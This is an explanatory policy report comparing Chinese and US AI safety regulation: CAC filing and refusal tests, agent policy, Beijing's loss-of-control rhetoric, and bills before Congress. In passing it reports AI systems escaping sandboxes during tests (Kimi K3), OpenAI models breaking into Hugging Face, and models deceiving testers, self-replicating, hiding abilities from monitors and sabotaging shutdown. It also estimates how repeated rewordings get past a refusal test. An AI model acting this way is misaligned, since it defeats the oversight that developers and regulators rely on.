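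3. It tests refusals in both directions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of legitimate questions, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether.
4. It sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can then question the model themselves.
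5. The provincial office forwards the file to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the company gets a filing number, which it must display, and can launch.

A company that builds an app on another firm's model goes through a shorter registration, but the underlying model must already have a filing. This excludes American models that have none. By October 2026 Beijing alone had filed 259 models and registered 195 products, according to *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

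Of the 31 risks, eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as subversion, separatism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, seven are violations of people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers. In the same 2024 document, TC260 told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or could help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but it attached no test questions or pass marks to these risks.

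The pass marks would also be too low for catastrophic misuse. A model that refused 95% of requests for help with a nerve agent would pass the refusal test. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure may be lower, because a model that refuses one wording will usually refuse similar ones. But a 5% failure rate that a regulator can accept for offensive remarks is much more serious when one success could kill thousands of people.

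The Standard reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at the UK's AI Security Institute. None of the 31 risks would lead a company to test whether a model can do this.

### Labels on what AI makes

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard that sets the technical format. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, and a hidden label in the file's data that identifies the provider and gives the content a number. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and mark posts as AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated.

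A user can ask for an image without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling it and must keep a record for at least six months. The rules help people trace deepfakes but do not affect what a model can do.

### The May 2026 policy on agents

An AI agent can book a flight or edit a database itself, so checking the text it produces is not enough. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named three risks: leaks of private information, actions beyond the agent's authority, and *xingwei shikong*, which Reuters translated as "operational loss of control".

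China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes a policy that divides decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the final say, and an agent may not go beyond what they have authorised.

China's policy document on AI agents reads more like a target for the industry than a duty that a company could breach when it addresses improper behaviour by agents. Reuters wrote that "the rules require developers to improve their ability" to detect, block and recover from such behaviour. In the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, that wording is in a passage on improving toolchains that also encourages research into frameworks and components. Lawyers writing on Mondaq likewise call it a policy document that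 shows where regulators are heading.

China's stricter requirements for AI agents are still to come. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. However, the Chinese text only promises to "support the formulation of" mandatory standards in such fields.

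### The mandatory standard in preparation

In July 2026 China's standardisation authority approved a project to draft a mandatory national standard, whose title translates as "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". Yi (2026) described the standard as the first of its kind in the world in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with a standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The drafters want to turn general safety principles into requirements that inspectors can test. Regulators could then use the test results to decide which products may enter the market.

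That would be a considerable change. Yi's list of risks includes agents that exceed their permissions, misuse tools or drift from what the user intended, and none of these depends on whether the output is politically acceptable. An agent could then fail because of how it handled a password, for example.

However, the standard will cover products and services offered to the public. The agents that broke out of American laboratories in 2026 did so during tests. If the same thing happened at a Chinese developer before launch, the standard would probably not apply.

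China already regulates some AI agents through the devices they come installed on. In November 2026 the industry ministry tightened its checks on phones, tablets and wearables with pre-installed agents, according to *工信部为智能体终端立规*, an article on the Chinese technology site 天极网. Makers must test the agent together with the device, and have it assessed for fraud risk, before the device gets network access. Before upgrading an agent remotely, a company must send the ministry a plan covering the timing, the number of users and the data protection measures. Afterwards it must submit a report, and experts evaluate the upgrade before the full service can begin. The ministry has considerable power over these companies because phones need its approval to connect to Chinese networks. However, the checks concern permissions, data and fraud, and they don't apply to developers that offer their agents only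 through a website.

### How guidance hardens

The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators use it as a yardstick when dealing with companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). So a company that ignores it takes a risk, though the size of that risk is hard to measure from outside.

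TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots show how guidance can gain force. They had no legal standing of their own, but companies had to submit a security assessment, and officials used the requirements to judge it because they needed some standard. A recommended national standard based on the requirements took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that disregards it is unlikely to get a filing number.

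Identity codes for agents are also moving from guidance towards binding rules, and faster. In June 2026 the market regulator published seven national standards on how agents connect with one another, and said it would in due course make those on identity codes mandatory, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). By November the industry ministry was telling companies to refer to these standards and give each pre-installed agent a unique code.

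The next candidate is the filing system. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), quotes a new national plan for the digital economy up to 2030 that calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and human-like chatbots. If the CAC carries this out, it will have a reason to write tests for what agents do, and the Framework's list of bad behaviour would be an obvious place to start.

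Liability rules could also give official guidance legal weight. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published a draft under which an AI company that had obeyed the law and taken reasonable measures against harmful output could face reduced liability, or none, etnet reported. A company could defend its measures as reasonable by showing that it had followed official guidance.

Two years after TC260 first wrote about loss of control, no binding Chinese rule requires developers to test models for it. Industry pledges are even further from being law. In November 2026, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a self-discipline pact on agents, according to 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

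### The general AI law

The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no draft reached the legislature. 人民网's *推动人工智能安全高效发展* (2024) records that in March 2024 the legislature's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, promised only to study the ethical and safety questions further. By 2025 the yearly plan no longer listed the law and referred instead to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Carnegie Endowment describes Beijing's approach in these years as a series of small changes to existing rules.

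Officials became more definite in 2026:

- In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster *research* on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
- In May Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, listed "comprehensive legislation" on AI among the year's priorities, as Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported.
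- On 31 July the NDRC's spokesperson said that work on "an artificial intelligence law" would speed up, according to Tang (2026), in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*.

Wang Ruomeng's promise of faster legislation, made for the NDRC on 3 November, was the most detailed. Báo Mới reported that the rules would extend to data, computing power and algorithms, that companies could run supervised trials in particular industries, and that officials would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer fit. Wang also said developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If a law made that compulsory, China would have an incident-reporting duty comparable to Europe's.

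It is unclear whether China will pass a single AI law. The State Council's plan for 2026 mentions legislation on AI's healthy development alongside separate work on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. China Policy quotes the lawyer Wang Xinrui, who expects "small-incision" laws, meaning short ones on particular problems, because AI products change so quickly.

The legislative timetable is another reason to be cautious about expecting an AI law soon. On 16 October the State Council discussed AI and called for stronger risk assessment, but the draft laws it sent to the legislature that day concerned teachers and prices, according to *中国国常会* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao. A government draft normally needs the State Council's approval before its first reading, and at the usual pace adoption would come at least four months after that reading. A contested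 law could take much longer.

### The same launch in San Francisco

An American developer can release a new chatbot to the public without asking any federal body. No federal statute requires it to test the model for dangerous abilities, and the White House accord is voluntary. Ordinary law still forbids deceiving consumers and allows lawsuits if the product harms someone, but it mostly matters after release.

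California requires more. Under its frontier statute, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above the compute threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the time it releases each new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessment. Neither document needs state approval.

| | China | United States |
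|---|---|---|
| Official acceptance before a public launch | Yes, from the CAC | None |
| Tests before launch | Content, refusals and training data, with fixed pass marks | None under federal law; in California, large developers assess catastrophic risk by their own methods |
| Models used only inside the company | Outside the generative AI measures | California's statute covers catastrophic risk from internal use |
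| Reports of dangerous incidents | No general duty for frontier developers; network security incidents must be reported | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Top fine | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | $1 million per violation under California's statute |

### More rules, but mostly about content?

China regulates AI more than the United States does, whether the measure is binding national rules or the power to stop a launch. A small Hangzhou start-up must do more before opening a modest chatbot to the public than federal law requires of OpenAI. The usual summary adds that China mostly regulates content.

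The second half holds as a description of the rules now in force, and even more so of their enforcement. In its 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, Beijing's internet regulator removed 2,337 accounts, 57 apps and 92,800 pieces of content, 科技日报 reported. The cases that People's Daily Online describes are similar. Police detained a man who had used AI to invent a story about officials in disciplinary trouble, and a Shanghai court gave two people prison terms over an app that produced obscene material. (They have appealed.)

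There are exceptions, most of them recent. The checks on pre-installed agents concern permissions and fraud. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, to its list of restricted exports, and exporters had to register them from that day. According to Zaobao, the ministry argued that the technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure or could reach malicious groups. Those are severe harms, but the measure restricts foreign access to the technology and does not require anyone to build it more safely. Technology already published as open source is exempt.

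China's filing system gives it a real advantage over the EU and the US. The Cyberspace Administration of China already decides which chatbots may launch, so it could add questions on pathogens or cyberattacks to the test bank without waiting for the legislature. The EU has no such checkpoint, and the US would need a new law to create one. This advantage would matter a great deal if Chinese leaders decided to act quickly.

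But a check at launch would miss an agent that escapes during internal testing, and it may miss a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download but runs no public service in China. To cover those cases, the CAC would have to regulate development itself, which the 2023 measures expressly exclude.

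## Why does Beijing warn of loss of control and still push AI forward?

The Chinese AI scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the 2023 rules on generative AI "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The Carnegie Endowment reports that people in Party circles often use the phrase. Anyone who accepts it can warn that AI may escape human control and still want more AI sooner, because depending on American technology also looks dangerous. The phrase leaves open how much control is enough, and Beijing has changed its answer several times since 2017.

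### Four eras since 2017

In their Carnegie Endowment history of these changes, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten rules when they feel technologically secure and loosen them when they fear falling behind or when the economy weakens.

| Era | How things looked from Beijing | Leading agency | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the US in AI; growth of about 6.5% a year | Ministry of Science and Technology | Heavy investment, hardly any rules |
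| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Leading in facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | CAC | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes; penalties for technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and American chip controls; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | CAC, with the NDRC gaining influence | Softer rules on generative AI; a general AI law delayed |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Confident in AI again; weak economy | Unsettled | Labelling rules; closer control of leading developers |

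The last era began when DeepSeek, a start-up linked to a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1 that performed about as well as the best American ones. Leaders regained confidence, but venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that technological confidence and economic growth had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, so they did not predict which would have more influence. They did see early signs of control. Provincial officials reportedly screened investors before they met DeepSeek's managers, and some of its employees reportedly handed in their passports.

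It is doubtful that the economy and China's perceived position in AI have now conflicted for the first time, because they also conflicted in the first era the same account describes. Between 2017 and 2020, the economy grew steadily while leaders thought China was behind in AI, and the government left AI almost unregulated. Policy followed China's perceived position in AI rather than the economy. If that pattern had held, Beijing would have tightened its rules after DeepSeek's success despite the weak economy.

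China's labelling rules, measures on human-like chatbots and stricter checks on pre-installed agents all appeared or took effect after mid-2025, but nothing like the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 has followed. Officials have promoted AI as eagerly as they have regulated it, often at the same time. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, for example, came out in September 2025 amid what the Jamestown Foundation (2025) called a "flurry" of AI announcements. Since early 2026 Beijing has pushed to integrate AI into every industry, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

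It is also hard to say how secure Chinese leaders feel. In a commentary for a Chinese reading society, Zhou Li (2026) celebrated that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison. But Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). If outsiders infer the leaders' confidence from their policies, they cannot then use that confidence to explain the policies.

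A simpler explanation is that Chinese regulators respond to products as they become prominent. They wrote rules on recommendation algorithms when hundreds of millions of people used them, on chatbots after ChatGPT, and on agents when agents spread. This explains the subject and timing of each rule better than the cycle does. The cycle better explains how strict the rules are, such as why the CAC dropped the harshest demands from its draft chatbot rules within three months in 2023. Even in that supposedly permissive period, companies held back their chatbots for months until the CAC had finished.

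### From scientists to Party leaders

Concern about catastrophic risk reached Chinese policy largely through academics. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the example of Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper about general AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human beings. He and his co-authors expected this to be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. Gao sits on several government advisory bodies, and by 2024 he was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. He had access to these leaders, though that does not show what he told them.

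Later in 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep it "always under human control". The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. In July 2026, Xi Jinping used almost the same words at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

The official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025 also included a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated the list in Shanghai, and the Party journal *Qiushi* published it again in November 2026. Once a leader has used such a phrase, a ministry can cite it when it drafts a rule or asks for staff.

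Universities, ministries and standards bodies also share people and ideas. Fudan University published a report on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) for the Shanghai conference. Its expert advisers included a specialist from China's electronics standards institute. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that highly autonomous AI had shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication, and TC260's frameworks discuss both. Similar wording alone cannot show who influenced whom, because Chinese experts also read the same foreign research and attend the same conferences as everyone else.

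### The China AI Safety and Development Association

These experts' most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

In November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes. Chinese scientists attended, and some began to want one for China. In June 2024 several of them welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference. A month later the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that presented them as such.

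The government did not choose among them. CnAISDA, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. One of those groups had done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been included to represent industrial development.

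Several of the people involved have spoken bluntly about extinction. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on the subject. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, publicly announced the association.

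CnAISDA had very little power when Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025. It seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA didn't test models, although some of its members did. Its website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

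Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' fears are genuine, but that the government probably supported the experts mainly to gain a place in international discussions. This support gave the experts a platform and Beijing representation without burdening any Chinese developer. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments, which are also voluntary.

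### Signs that the concern is genuine

Xi gave the most authoritative statement so far in a July 2026 speech, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors evidence of that willingness. Right after his remark on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint, in *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), read as a jab at American chip restrictions.

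On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) described deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. More alarming still, Qing Yuan wrote, frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website republished this part under a title that translates as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

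*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers understand the term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The context favours the stronger translation, because Qing Yuan had already described advanced agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution. The warning about human survival does not depend on the translation.

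The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants "red lines" for safety and room for companies to experiment, and attacks export controls and "clubs" that bypass the United Nations. Because rival blocs will not agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is a sensible way to build trust between hostile governments, but it delays work on the danger Qing Yuan finds most alarming.

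Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, sounded more practical when he told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle of preventing loss of control to threats to human survival. Regulators would have little need to explain this to Chinese companies if they cared only about foreign audiences.

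### How Beijing answered the American appeal

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI. China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook", as Channel NewsAsia reported. On 14 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering". A day later he was more conciliatory and spoke of promptly strengthening safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

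Chinese state media had not dismissed the danger. On 10 September a state news site carried a Global Times report on researchers at Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation. Early in the year, the People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, had printed an interview in which the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to rush. He aimed this partly at rich countries with advanced technology. State media nevertheless treated American executives' calls for a slower pace as a plot.

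Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* explains this by arguing that some American companies are using talk of risk to raise barriers to entry, and that politicians in Washington are using it to justify more chip controls. The claim about companies applies Stigler's theory of regulatory capture to Anthropic and OpenAI. The suspicion is reasonable up to a point, since a pause agreed among the leading developers would protect their lead. But a self-interested proposal can also be a good one, and the editorial does not explain what a fair slowdown would look like.

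In the essay that listed his six risks, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to Chinese infrastructure. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, the Singapore law professor Henry Gao concluded that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian task. But Chen's job is to look for foreign threats, so his list may reflect his ministry's views more than the whole leadership's. His worry was also plausible, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

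Some Chinese developers expect whoever leads in AI to face loss of control first. Engineers told Mint that an existential threat looked distant because they still trailed American laboratories by months or more. Xu of Huawei said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they "also feel the risks". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories believe they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

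That plan works only if American companies solve the problems and share the solutions in time. With a gap of three to eight months, a Chinese developer might reach a dangerous ability before anyone has published a reliable safeguard against it.

### Why open weights matter so much

China's leading developers mostly publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* begins its account of this ecosystem with two shocks in late 2022, the American controls on advanced chips and the release of ChatGPT. Chinese developers had to compete with richer companies with better hardware. By giving models away, they could win users abroad and weaken rivals who charged for access.

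Zhou Li explicitly describes this as a contest between two routes, open and closed. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their weights, and their models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. In his view, this challenges a business model that earns high profits by keeping models closed. Open models also have a domestic benefit, because a Chinese province could not afford to train a frontier model but, as Singer and Sheehan note, can build its own applications cheaply with open ones.

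Open release also has a moral appeal in China. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his blog that everyone should have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that readers overwhelmingly supported the post and that a state-owned news outlet covered it sympathetically. Liu's wish to prevent a few companies from monopolising powerful AI is a kind of safety concern, but it is a reason against withholding models.

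Supporters also defend open models on safety grounds. Fu Ying has conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find faults. Hugging Face's experience gives this argument some support. The company used an open Chinese model to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

But nobody can recall published weights. Zhou lists Kimi K3, which bypassed the British institute's test environment in August, among the models that are free to download. If Beijing took its warnings literally, it would eventually have to forbid a company like Moonshot to publish a model. That would hurt Chinese industry far more than another framework would, and it would strengthen the closed American companies' case against open models. For the same reason, Chinese officials may find it easier to write rules for agents, which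 run as services, than for the models underneath them.

### Sincere, diplomatic or domestic?

Observers tend to explain Beijing's warnings in three ways. Some think leaders really fear losing control of AI. Others see the warnings as diplomacy, meant to win influence over global rules and discredit American restrictions. Still others think the Party cares above all about its own control of society. All three explanations fit the speeches, but they lead to different expectations about policy.

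| Reading | What Beijing would do next |
|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Require tests for dangerous abilities, including in models that a company uses only internally, and stop some open-weight releases |
| Diplomacy | Issue strong statements around summits, build international bodies, and refuse outsiders access to Chinese models |
| Domestic control | Tighten rules on public services, identities and companies' foreign ties, and leave laboratories' internal testing mostly alone |

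The diplomatic reading explains the timing well. The *Qiushi* essay came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and CnAISDA has had an international focus from the start. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and says much the same of America's unwillingness to bind its industry by treaty. But diplomacy alone does not explain a Chinese-language list of shutdown failures, or a mandatory technical standard for agents that will mostly burden Chinese companies.

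Domestic control fits the binding rules best, since most of them concern content and services offered to the public. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The Party may also have found that control slows growth less than it feared. Approvals of generative AI services rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that controls eased partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does much less damage than a post that millions share.

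This reading does not easily explain the recent attention to agents that escape test environments or hide their abilities, since those behaviors have little to do with censorship. Yet a party that wants to control everything important has its own reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Fear for the regime and fear for humanity could therefore produce the same rule, and the rule alone would not show which fear motivated it.

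Of the possible explanations, sincere fear has the least support in binding law, which still requires no tests for loss of control. The speeches may be sincere nonetheless. Officials may believe that Chinese models are not yet dangerous enough, as Xu suggested, or they may be waiting for the agent standard. But the lack of required tests suggests that their fear is not yet strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of acting on it.

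In the near term Beijing will probably tighten its rules on agents that the public uses, leave development inside laboratories alone and keep encouraging open release. That forecast could change if the agent standard includes tests for sandbox escape or deception and sets pass marks for them. Chinese companies would then have to prove, for the first time, that they can keep a model under control. A standard that covers only permissions, passwords and fraud would be useful, but it would not show that Beijing is acting on its warnings about loss of control, because a government worried only about order and consumer protection would write the same one.

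## What would the bills before Congress require?

The AI safety proposals in Congress at the end of 2026 range from mandatory safety reports to 20-year prison sentences. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Commerce Department oversee the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut systems down. Senators were negotiating other plans in the autumn. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to halt the most advanced AI development until a new department has written rules for it.

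### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* It grew out of their June draft and kept its casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained a model on more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to. A company's duties increase with its revenue and its spending on AI development, both counted over the previous three years:

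- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, including the results of its risk assessments. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.
- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register with the department, publish a safety framework and follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Normally every three months, it must send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.
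- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an "independent verification organisation" that holds a licence from the department.

The annual auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, and a company could make those promises easy to keep. The verification organisation judges whether the promises are good enough, a judgement the EU's Code of Practice leaves to the AI Office. The organisation can see unredacted records and question staff, and it reports to the company and the department at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the organisation has another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate.

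A model passes only if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $400 billion and estimates a 3% chance that it causes a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $300 billion, so the model passes. At 5%, the expected loss is $500 billion, so the model fails. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points, so verifiers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

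The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with new findings. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other breaches would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

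The department could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the department would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model itself.

Trahan has since moved away from this text. On 19 November she published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but no bill text had followed a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

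### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend individual accounts. It sets a $100 million threshold for a system's computing costs and a $500 million threshold for the revenue of the company that offers the system to others.

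Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail. Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

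The bill does not require a company to test its models or publish anything about them.

### Plans in the Senate

Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been reworking an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. In September, Reuters reported that they were debating a "duty of care", which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand evidence of those precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which would largely determine how strict the duty was. A final text would also have to settle whether the government could block a model.

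Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, write safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and before developers released a model, independent auditors would check that they met the standards. Developers would have to report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents. Cantwell also wants an emergency line to Beijing, modelled on the Cold War "red phone". Her proposal is still an outline, but the Democratic victory in November puts her in line to chair the committee, so the framework may shape the bill that reaches a vote there.

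### Pausing development and banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

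The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale might meet that definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower one from the bill's launch on 23 September, which requires AI to exceed human performance across "most domains". Both definitions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

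Casar also described a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Read literally, the part about deception could outlaw current models, since developers have already reported models that deceive their testers.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

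| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Highest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers | Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
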